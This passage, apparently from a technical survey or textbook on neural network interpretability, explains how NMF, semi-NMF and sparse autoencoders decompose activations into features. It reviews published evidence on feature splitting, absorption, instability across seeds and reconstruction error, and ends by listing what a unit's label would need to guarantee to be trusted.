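*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses NMF to reduce GoogLeNet's activations to few enough pieces for a person to look at. For layer mixed4d, A has a row for each of the 196 positions and a column for each of the 528 channels. With six groups, Z and D would hold 4,344 numbers in place of A's 103,488. A viewer would see six pictures, each made by feature visualization from one column of D, and six heatmaps showing where in the image each group is strong.

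The designer first has to decide which inputs to include in the factorization. Olah and colleagues factorized one image at a time, so the groups fit that image closely but do not transfer to other images. Even if two photographs each have a group that looks like a dog's head, the two groups may contain different channels.

Another choice is which numbers to factorize. Suppose that an image of a dog on grass gives these values for three channels, where the gradient is the rate at which the score for "Labrador retriever" rises with the activation, and the attribution is the activation times the gradient:

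| Channel | Activation | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Floppy ear | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Snout | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Factorizing activations gives the most weight to grass, which the network detected but did not use for this class. Factorizing gradients gives the most weight to the snout, which is hidden in this photograph but would raise the score if it appeared. Factorizing attributions leaves only the ear. Olah and colleagues recommend activations to show what the network detected, gradients to show what would change its behavior, and attributions to show what caused its current behavior. A display needs a label identifying which of these was factorized, because a viewer could easily mistake a large grass group for a reason for the classification. Gradients and attributions can also be negative, so plain NMF cannot factorize them without adjustment.

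Groups fitted separately to two layers may be unrelated, which makes it hard to follow how the network builds later detections from earlier ones. To connect them, Olah and colleagues split each activation in the earlier layer among the later layer's groups, in proportion to its attribution to each. If a fur channel has an activation of 6 at one position and contributes twice as much to a later "head" group as to a later "body" group, it becomes two entries, 4 for "head" and 2 for "body". At another position, where it contributes only to "body", the entries are 0 and 6. Factorizing the enlarged matrix tends to produce one fur group for heads and another for bodies. They were not confident that this was the best method.

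The number of groups is a compromise between a short list and a complete one. Olah and colleagues also gave up some accuracy by using NMF, because a factorization that allows negative numbers can reconstruct the activations better with the same number of groups. They preferred NMF because its groups seemed more independent and meaningful, but they based this on their experience with the method, not on a test.

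### Groups shared by many images

CRAFT, introduced by Fel, Picard and colleagues, fits one set of groups to many images of a class. It collects the images that a network assigns to the class, including those it misclassifies, and cuts them into crops. It then averages each crop's activations over all positions and factorizes the resulting matrix A, in which each row describes what a crop contains but not where.

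For a new image, CRAFT keeps D fixed and computes only the non-negative strengths that best rebuild the activation, so a group keeps its meaning from one image to the next. For the class "chain saw", the groups seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. CRAFT also gave a possible explanation for why a ResNet50 classifier mistook an astronaut on the Moon for a shovel. The two most influential groups looked like dirt and ski pants, which are common in photographs of people shoveling.

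Fixed groups can fit new images poorly. If D contains (1, 1) and (0, 1) from the ear-and-snout example, the activation (1, 4) gets strengths of 1 and 3 and fits exactly. The activation (3, 1) doesn't fit. The closest non-negative combination is 2 of the first group and none of the second, which gives (2, 2), so the display would show a whole face and miss the extra ear activation. The two single neurons would fit (3, 1) exactly. Factorizations that fit the original data equally well can therefore differ on new inputs, and a display should report the reconstruction error for the displayed image as well as the average.

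A group can be strong without affecting the answer, so CRAFT measures importance separately. It multiplies each group's strength by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, runs the rest of the network and records the class score. The importance of group i is its total Sobol index:

Sᵢ = (average variance of the score when only group i varies) / (total variance of the score)

If the score were three times the first group's contribution plus the second's, and both groups had a strength of 1, the indices would be 0.9 and 0.1. When Fel and colleagues removed groups in order of importance, the class score fell faster with this ranking than with one based on TCAV. This is good evidence that the ranking reflects the network's computation, but the test runs on rebuilt activations, so anything the groups fail to rebuild is missing before any group is removed.

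The choice of layer also affects the groups. Near the output, a network represents all the images of a class similarly, so distinct things can merge into one group that is hard to understand. CRAFT takes the 10 percent of crops on which such a group is strongest and factorizes their activations in an earlier layer. This splits the group into smaller ones, which the viewer can inspect in turn.

### Comparison with principal components and k-means

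Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that several methods solve the same problem, A ≈ ZDᵀ, under different restrictions. NMF requires non-negative entries. Principal component analysis requires the columns of D to be at right angles. K-means clustering requires each row of Z to contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so every input belongs to exactly one group.

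They compared the three methods on the last layer before the output in three image networks, using 10 classes with 16,000 images each. These are the results for ResNet50:

| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Strengths equal to zero | Change between subsets of images | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
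| k-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 | 0.29 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) has the lowest reconstruction error for a given number of components because it is defined to minimize that error. However, all of its components are active on every image, and they change more than the groups from the other methods when the images change. Its reconstructions can also contain negative values, which a ReLU layer never produces. Since PCA describes variation, it may leave out a dog's head if the head appears in every photograph of the class. K-means assigns each image to a single group, so an image of a dog on grass has to count as either dog or grass. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) can show both. It is slightly less accurate than PCA, and its groups are nearly as stable as those of k-means.

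Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF is the best compromise of the three, and the figures support this for a display that needs several readable units per image. But NMF's error of 0.57 is still large, and on MobileNetV2, another of the networks, it was 0.75, so the groups give only a rough summary of the layer. The stability figures come from subsets of images of the same class, so they don't show that the groups would remain stable with a different kind of image.

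### Semi-NMF in language models

The activations of many language models can be negative, because the MLP blocks use functions such as GeLU or multiply two signals together. Applying NMF would require shifting or discarding the negative values, which Barez and colleagues warn may distort the structure of the activations. Semi-NMF allows negative values in D, so a group can give a neuron a negative weight, but the group's strength must still be zero or more.

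Semi-NMF still adds groups together, but the groups are no longer strictly parts, because one group can lower a neuron's activation while another raises it. It also allows more choices of groups. For the activations (2, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 3), the groups can also be (1, −5) and (0, 1), since 2 times the first plus 12 times the second gives (2, 2). Making the groups readable therefore requires some other restriction.

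Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, limit the size of each group. After each update, they keep the neuron weights with the largest absolute values in each group and set the rest to zero. They keep 1 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, or about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in an MLP block, and 5 percent for the smaller GPT-2.

Shafran and colleagues learned between 100 and 400 groups per layer from only 200 sentences. They sampled 20 concepts from Neuronpedia, had GPT-4o-mini write 10 sentences about each, and recorded the MLP activations at every token.

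A viewer can inspect a group from three sides:

- Its column of D lists its neurons and their weights. These are neurons of the model itself, so a viewer can look up each one.
- Its column of Z lists its strength on every token in the data. One group was strongest on forms of the word "resonate", and another on phrases about establishing or enacting something, such as police imposing curfews.
- The weighted sum of its neurons' output weights is the vector that the group adds to the residual stream. Comparing this vector with the model's vocabulary shows which tokens the group makes more likely.

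When Shafran and colleagues tested the groups' effects, they labeled groups in early layers using the strengths in Z and groups in later layers using the output vector, because earlier research had found that each method works better in those layers.

### How the groups compare with other units

To test whether a label fits a group, Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write five sentences that matched the label and five neutral ones. For each sentence, they took the highest cosine similarity between any token's activation and the group. They then averaged these values for each set of sentences. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the matching average to the neutral average, so it is positive when the matching average is higher.

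More than 75 percent of the groups had positive scores across most layers and models. In Llama, the average score was 2.99 in layer 0, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in layer 31. If these are natural logarithms, the typical ratios are about 20, 2.2 and 1.6, so in some layers a group responds only modestly more to its concept than to everything else. The test also treats each group as a single direction, without using the strengths the factorization would assign.

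The groups scored about as well as features from large public sparse autoencoders, and better than autoencoders with 100 features trained on the same 200 sentences. Neither comparison is quite fair. The groups came from sentences written to illustrate clear concepts, while the public features were sampled at random from autoencoders trained on ordinary text. The small autoencoders had far less data than they normally need, and Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that training them was unstable.

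In the second test, which was steering, Shafran and colleagues amplified a group while the model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini graded the text from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. They took the harmonic mean of the two grades, which is low if either grade is low, and kept the best result over seven strengths and both signs. In Llama, the groups averaged 0.10 in layer 0, 0.45 in layer 23 and 0.31 in layer 31.

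These scores were higher than those of the autoencoder features in every layer tested. They often matched or exceeded those of a difference of means from 72 sentences with the concept and 72 without it, a strong result for a method that uses no labels. But 0.45 out of 2 is still low. In later layers the test is also partly circular, because a group's label came from the tokens its vector promotes, and the grader then looked for that label in the text. Barez and colleagues describe semi-NMF as competitive with sparse autoencoders on small-scale evaluations, but note that systematic large-scale comparisons are still limited.

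Shafran and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the starting values and got similar average scores. The method therefore reliably finds groups of similar quality, but the scores don't measure whether it finds the same groups each time. A viewer needs to know this before treating a particular group as a fact about the model.

### Groups built from shared neurons

Since a group is a list of neurons, a display can show which neurons two groups share. Shafran and colleagues factorized activations from sentences about units of time and found a group for each day of the week. The seven groups shared a core of neurons and had little overlap with randomly chosen groups. The Saturday and Sunday groups shared more neurons with each other than with the groups for other days.

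They then amplified these sets of neurons in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the logit (score) of each day's name as the next word. Amplifying the core raised all seven logits by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's logit and usually lowered the others. Thursday's exclusive neurons, for example, raised "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered "Saturday" by 1.7. Tuesday's raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5 but lowered "Monday" by 3.3.

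This experiment is the best argument for groups as a unit. Seven directions labeled with the days would not show a viewer that the model builds them from shared neurons, and a display of single neurons would show the core neurons only as units that respond to every day. The experiment also suggests that a polysemantic neuron may be a component that several groups reuse. However, the exclusive neurons show little sign of the circular order of the days that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2. Monday's exclusive neurons lower "Tuesday", although Saturday's raise "Sunday" slightly.

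Factorizing the groups themselves produces broader groups, such as one for days of the week in general. To test whether this hierarchy exists in the model, Shafran and colleagues compared the tokens that a broad parent group promotes with those that its narrower children promote. In Llama, 46 percent of the children's top tokens were also among the parent's, compared with 5 percent for randomly chosen children. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 37 and 0 percent. Shafran and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the hierarchy is not an artifact of the method, but the evidence is weaker than that because the second factorization fits the parents to rebuild their children, so some overlap is expected. A better control would build parents from unrelated groups in the same way.

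### The limits of a short list

A hundred groups are far easier to look through than 14,336 neurons, but they can only cover what was in the data. The 200 sentences about 20 concepts could not have produced a group for a topic that none of them mentioned, even if the layer represents it. Raising the number of groups from 100 to 400 generally improved the detection scores, but worsened them in layer 12 of Gemma. Shafran and colleagues suggest that this layer may have had fewer meaningful concepts than groups.

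Superposition makes the limit more serious. If a layer has more features than neurons, a list with fewer groups than neurons must omit or merge some features. Merging is harmless when the features always occur together in the data, but a viewer can't tell from the group whether they also occur together in other data.

One option is to make a separate list of groups for each class. In the comparison by Fel and colleagues, the k-means result implies 20 groups per class, since only one strength in 20 is nonzero. At that rate, the 1,000 classes that ResNet50 recognizes would produce 20,000 groups for a layer of 2,048 neurons. Many would probably be duplicates, such as a grass group for every animal that stands on grass, and a viewer would have to know the class before choosing a list.

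A single factorization can also have more groups than neurons, but Barez and colleagues note that NMF with large dictionaries requires a lot of computation. A more fundamental problem is that with at least as many groups as neurons, treating each neuron as its own group reconstructs every activation perfectly, so minimizing reconstruction error cannot favor any other grouping over single neurons. Learning a larger set of units requires another objective, such as using as few of them as possible on each input.

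## Dictionary features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a set of units that outnumber a layer's neurons, and rebuilds each of the layer's activations from only a few of those units. Barez and colleagues trace the approach to studies of vision in the 1990s, which learned a dictionary of small patterns from natural images and found a surprising match with the activity of cells in the visual cortex. For every input, older methods usually ran a separate search for the best strength of each unit. This is too slow for language models, so an SAE has an encoder that estimates all the strengths in one step.

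### How an SAE works

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time one of Anthropic's commercial language models. For an activation vector x and a dictionary of n features, their SAE works as follows:

1. The encoder gives each feature a score, zᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ, where wᵢ is the feature's encoder vector and bᵢ is a constant.
2. A sparsity rule turns the score into the feature's activation, fᵢ. Here the rule is ReLU.
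3. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector as x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + … + fₙdₙ, where dᵢ is the feature's decoder vector.

Training adjusts the weights over many activation vectors to reduce the average loss:

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features. A larger λ makes the features sparser but increases the reconstruction error.

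The penalty is meant to limit the number of active features. It doesn't use that number directly because small changes to the weights almost never change it, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Without the factor |dᵢ|, the SAE could halve the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector, leaving just as many features active. Many other SAEs prevent this by fixing the length of the decoder vectors at 1 instead.

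Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, point out that the penalty also makes activations too small. If one feature of length 1 is present at strength 2 and λ is 0.4, the loss for an activation f is (2 − f)² + 0.4f, which is lowest at f = 1.8 rather than 2. Later designs avoid this problem by changing the sparsity rule. The table applies four rules to features with scores of 3, 2, 0.5 and −1.

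| Rule | What stays active | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Positive scores | 3, 2, 0.5, 0 |
| JumpReLU | Scores above a threshold learned for each feature (here 1) | 3, 2, 0, 0 |
| TopK | The k highest scores (here k = 1) | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK | The highest scores in a batch of inputs, with k per input on average | Depends on the batch |

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that a TopK feature's activity depends on the other features. In the table, the feature with a score of 2 is off under TopK only because another feature scored 3. So a TopK feature being off doesn't show that its pattern is absent.

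Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. In the largest dictionary, about 65 percent of the features were dead (never active in a sample of 10 million tokens), leaving about 12 million that were not.

### What a feature page shows

A viewer usually meets a dictionary feature on a page of its own, such as those on Neuronpedia. A typical page contains:

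- **Examples.** These are passages on which the feature is most active, with each token shaded by the feature's activation.
- **A histogram.** This shows how often the feature is active at each strength, leaving out zeros.
- **Output words.** These are the tokens that the feature makes most and least likely as the model's next word.
- **A label.** A language model usually writes it from the examples.

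The examples for one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature is also active on pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues trained the SAE only on text.

The examples and the histogram depend on the encoder, which determines when the feature is active. The output words depend on the decoder vector, which the feature adds to the activation. In the earlier example of stripes and brightness, an ideal SAE's decoder vector for stripes would be the difference of means, (1, 0), and its encoder vector would be close to the probe's direction, (1, −1)/√2.

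A label written from the examples describes the encoder, so it may not predict what amplifying the feature does, which depends on the decoder vector.

Whether a feature is active depends on its constant as well as its encoder vector. If wᵢ · x is 1, a ReLU feature is active when its constant is −0.5 and inactive when it is −1.5. Zhang and colleagues show that a single ReLU feature can only divide the space of activations along a flat boundary, so it can't pick out a concept whose activations lie in the middle of those of other concepts. Picking out such a concept takes several features, so a viewer who looks at one feature's page at a time would miss it.

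### Transcoders

An SAE describes what an activation contains but not how the network computed it. A transcoder is a related network that imitates an MLP block. It receives the block's input x, and its training compares the result with the block's output. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives the loss as

L = |x̂ − MLP(x)|² + λ Σ fᵢ

so the encoder reads what enters the block, and the decoder writes what leaves it.

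Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, introduced transcoders to trace how features affect one another. An SAE feature is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so its effects through an MLP block are hard to follow. With transcoders, the direct contribution of feature i to the score of a feature j in a later layer is fᵢ(dᵢ · wⱼ). If feature i has an activation of 3 and the dot product is 0.5, it adds 1.5. The dot product is the same for every input, so the contribution varies only with the activation.

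In language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable to people as SAEs. But a transcoder can match a block's outputs without computing them the same way, so a low error doesn't prove that the block uses the transcoder's features.

### Splitting and composition

Bricken and colleagues found that a feature in a small dictionary can split into several in a larger one. Their small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of characters, while a larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. If SAEs find the network's own features, a larger dictionary should instead find more of them and leave the earlier ones unchanged. In its summary of that work, Anthropic calls dictionary size a "knob" for the resolution at which researchers see the model.

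Some splits are harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. One SAE had one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase L and another for tokens starting with an uppercase L. Both are easy to recognize, and whether one feature or two is better depends on the task.

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only add detail. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features each, and moved features from one SAE into another. If adding a feature to a smaller dictionary reduces the reconstruction error, the feature must contain information that the dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the dictionary probably already covered that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Features tended to reduce the error when their cosine similarity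 to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary was therefore incomplete, and changing the dictionary size affects what a viewer can see as well as how finely it is divided.

Larger dictionaries also combine features. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small dictionary has six features, one for each of three colors and three shapes, and represents a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations and represent the blue square with only one. If the vectors for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular, the sparsity penalty is lower for the combined feature, for the same reason that it was lower for the diagonal than for the two neuron axes with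 the activation (2, 2). This is true even if the network represents color and shape separately.

To look for such combinations in GPT-2, they trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each vector. The parts of an Albert Einstein feature included science, famous people, astronomy, German and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, while guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

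This is good evidence that many features in large dictionaries share recognizable parts. It is weaker evidence that the parts are more basic than the features, because the parts come from another SAE with the same preference for sparsity. The parts also accounted for only 55 percent of the variance of the decoder vectors, so much of what distinguishes one feature from another remained unexplained.

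Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not find "canonical units of analysis", which they define as unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, but a larger dictionary is unlikely to solve the problem because it gives the SAE more room for features that combine concepts, such as "blue square".

### Absorption

A general feature can also fail to activate on some of the inputs it seems to cover. In one Gemma Scope SAE, feature 6510 looked like a detector for tokens that start with S. It did not activate on the token "short", although the model can name that token's first letter. Feature 1085, which activates on variants of "short", activated instead. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

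They trained a linear probe to find the direction for "starts with S". The decoder vector of feature 1085, the "short" feature, had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the value for feature 6510. But feature 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 was on other words, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S". Setting its activation to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After they removed the probe's direction from the feature's decoder vector, setting the activation to zero no longer had a significant effect. Feature 1085 was therefore supplying the information about the first letter.

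The sparsity penalty causes this, as it does with "blue square". The word "short" always starts with S, so a single feature that adds both pieces of information incurs a smaller penalty than two active features. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When the second occurred only with the first, the SAE learned one feature that was active on the first without the second, and another that added both. They also prove that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

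The problem is not visible on a feature page, because the page shows only inputs on which the feature is active. Every example on the page for feature 6510 could start with S, as its label predicts, even though the feature misses other words that start with S. Finding those misses requires a separate list of words that start with S. Similar misses could be serious in a feature used as an alarm for deception, where nobody has a complete list of cases.

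Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They probably undercounted it, because they included only cases where the general feature was completely inactive and one other feature had by far the largest effect. They tested only first letters, for which the right answers are known, so the rate for other concepts is uncertain. But the cause of absorption is present wherever one concept implies another, as "poodle" implies "dog".

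### Different features from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of one SAE with those of the other to maximize average similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE. The shared fraction was 42 percent for SAEs with 32,768 features trained on an MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30 percent for SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

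Features without a partner in the other run often had good labels. One run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The closest available partner in the other run was active on fragments of words. A viewer who saw only one of these dictionaries could not tell which features depended on the seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature of one SAE had a close match in the others. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75 percent of them. This test is easier to pass than the one in the Llama experiment because it compares only decoder vectors. The model and dictionary are also smaller.

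They then compared designs with similar numbers of active features. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of k.

| Design | Variance explained | Features found in at least 95% of other runs | Features found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 88% | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 89% | 52% | 9.7% |

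The variance explained is 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations. ReLU SAEs are the most reproducible but reconstruct the activations least accurately. More training reduces the share of TopK features that are unstable, but this share levels off at about 8 percent.

Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. The labels of unstable features also referred to word fragments and punctuation more often.

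The decoder vectors of the unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than those of the stable features, and the subspace they occupied closely matched from run to run. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 features in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a typical learned feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the plane in each run but divided it into different features. Similarly, one dictionary might cover the circle of weekdays with features centered on the days, and another with features centered between them.

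This explains how SAEs can find real structure in a network even when they learn different features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* uses the result as an example of an explanation that may be stable at one level and unstable at another. The instability still affects the feature page, because the page shows one feature and not the subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that other causes could produce some of the unstable features.

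Stable features are more likely to reflect the network. Most of them disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, so the SAE's design alone doesn't produce them. But recurrence only rules out errors that vary with the seed. Absorption results from the sparsity penalty, which is the same in every run, so a feature could have the same gap in all 96 dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that good functional behavior does not guarantee reproducible features, so other tests can't replace a comparison of seeds.

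### A test with 3,200 known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations whose features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave four SAE designs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, which nobody can do for a real network. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder vector was above 0.8.

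When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka, a design that nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, also recovered almost none. Yet these three designs explained about 67 percent of the variance, which many researchers would consider a reasonably good reconstruction.

In a more realistic version, the features ranged from very common to very rare. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common.

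These percentages count every feature equally, whether it is active three times in a million inputs or 60,000 times. Given the frequencies in the experiment, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all feature activity, and the most common 43 percent account for about 99 percent. TopK therefore missed most of the features but little of the activity. That may be good enough for displaying a typical input, but an auditor looking for rare behavior needs the missing features.

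Rarity does not explain the failure of the other three designs, which did even worse when all features were equally common. The artificial layer may be unusually crowded. About 20 of its 3,200 features were active, while under the rough formula from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, simple readings in 100 dimensions become unreliable above about 12. But TopK's success shows that the directions could be found. The experiment is strong evidence that an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the right features.

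### Trained features against frozen ones

In a real network, nobody knows the true features, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether these tests can tell a properly trained SAE from one that training could only partly change. They made three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder vectors stay fixed at random values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder vectors can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.
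- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder vectors stay fixed at random values, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

They trained each version on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. To test interpretability, they had GPT-4o-mini write a label for a feature and then use that label to decide which of 100 passages activate the feature. In the main comparison, average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs and 0.87 for the handicapped ones.

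Two other tests measured usefulness. Probing takes the single feature that best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately it classifies new texts. Causal editing transfers the activations of selected features from one word to another. For example, a good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still treating it as a city where people speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

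| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On each test, at least one handicapped version came close to the fully trained SAE, but no single version came close on every test. Korznikov and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that the handicapped versions "match" trained SAEs. Across 30 comparisons covering three layers and two designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, 21 for probing and 20 for causal editing.

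The handicaps also leave a lot of room for learning. A soft-frozen decoder vector can be 0.8 times its random starting vector plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction, so a substantial part of it can point at a real feature. Raising the required cosine similarity to the starting vector from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the perpendicular part from 0.6 to 0.31. With this tighter limit, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so the room for learning explains only part of the result.

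Both versions with a restricted decoder have a fully trained encoder. A label written from examples describes the encoder, so their good interpretability scores are less surprising than they seem. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7. The interpretability test can detect random encoders, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the network uses a feature's decoder vector.

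TopK lost its advantage on real activations, where its handicapped versions also came close to the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its success in the artificial test was an artifact of the simple setup. This doesn't follow from the comparison, because indirect tests that can't show that an SAE has found the right features also can't show that TopK has missed them. TopK also did better than the other designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial test with correlated features. With about 100 active features, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the others.

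Korznikov and colleagues describe the experiment with frozen parts as a criticism of the tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and it does not show that trained SAEs learn random features. They noticed that decoder vectors stay close to their starting values early in training, and suggest that SAEs may mostly learn to make good use of random vectors. The experiments with different seeds count against this for many features. If two runs each moved a vector toward the same true feature as far as the 0.8 limit allows, the two vectors would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.36. In GPT-2, about half of the TopK features had matches above 0.7 in nearly all the other runs, so they must have moved much further than the limit allows.

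### Better designs and practical uses

One response to these problems is to build better SAEs, but so far designs that do better on one problem have often done worse on another. TopK SAEs recovered known features best but were among the least stable across seeds. ReLU SAEs were the most stable but had the largest reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE did not eliminate absorption.

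Combining several training runs is more promising. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from independently trained SAEs, kept those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained a new SAE starting from them. The new SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance, but the method requires training several SAEs to get one. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new design also train the three handicapped versions and compare the results on each test.

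Another response is to give up the claim that an SAE finds the network's own features. Paulo and Belrose regard its features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. This is reasonable when a feature is only a starting point for further tests. A researcher who finds a feature for insecure code can test whether amplifying it makes the model write insecure code, and the result does not depend on whether an SAE trained with another seed would have the same feature.

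A useful but incomplete dictionary can provide evidence that something is present in a model, but it cannot show that something is absent. Paulo and Belrose point out that some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and so verify, for example, that the model will never lie. That would require a complete dictionary whose features are active whenever they should be.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

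An SAE's reconstruction error, x − x̂, is a vector that belongs to no feature, so no feature page shows it. If the activation is (3, 1) and the active features add up to (2, 1), the remaining (1, 0) still passes to the next layer and can affect the output. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent of the variance, so up to 35 percent was missing from the display. In their experiments, Chanin and colleagues added the error back to keep the model's output unchanged. Someone who then adjusts the features can see only the effects of the part that the dictionary covers.

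The missing part contains more than noise. When GPT-2's "make sure" feature was active, the error of the dictionary that lacked it rose 0.59 above its usual level, versus 0.29 for the dictionary that had it. Averaging over all inputs hides such differences because rare features barely affect the average. In the artificial test with varied frequencies, the rarer half of the features accounted for less than 1 percent of all feature activity, so an SAE could miss all of them and still score very well.

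Variance is also a poor guide to how much the part missing from a reconstruction matters to the model. Leask and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-2's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Their smallest dictionary preserved 91.5 percent of the performance lost by replacing the activations with zeros, and 87.6 percent of that lost by replacing them with their averages. A display that reports such a percentage should also show which replacement was the baseline.

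A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the active features show every concept the activation represents. For "short", the reconstruction can be perfect while the "starts with S" feature is inactive, because another feature supplies the missing direction. The error on each token measures how much of the activation the dictionary failed to rebuild, but detecting absorption requires checking the features against known examples of the concept.

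## When a unit's label can be trusted

The "starts with S" feature that stays off for "short" shows how a label can fit every example on a unit's page and still mislead a viewer. Labels fail in other ways as well. A viewer who reads "dogs" beside a unit is likely to assume all of the following:

- **Precision.** When the unit is on, a dog is present.
- **Recall.** When a dog is present, the unit is on.
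- **Generality.** Both of these hold for weak activations and new data, not only for the strongest examples in one dataset.
- **Effect.** Changing the unit's activation changes the network's behavior in a way that has to do with dogs.

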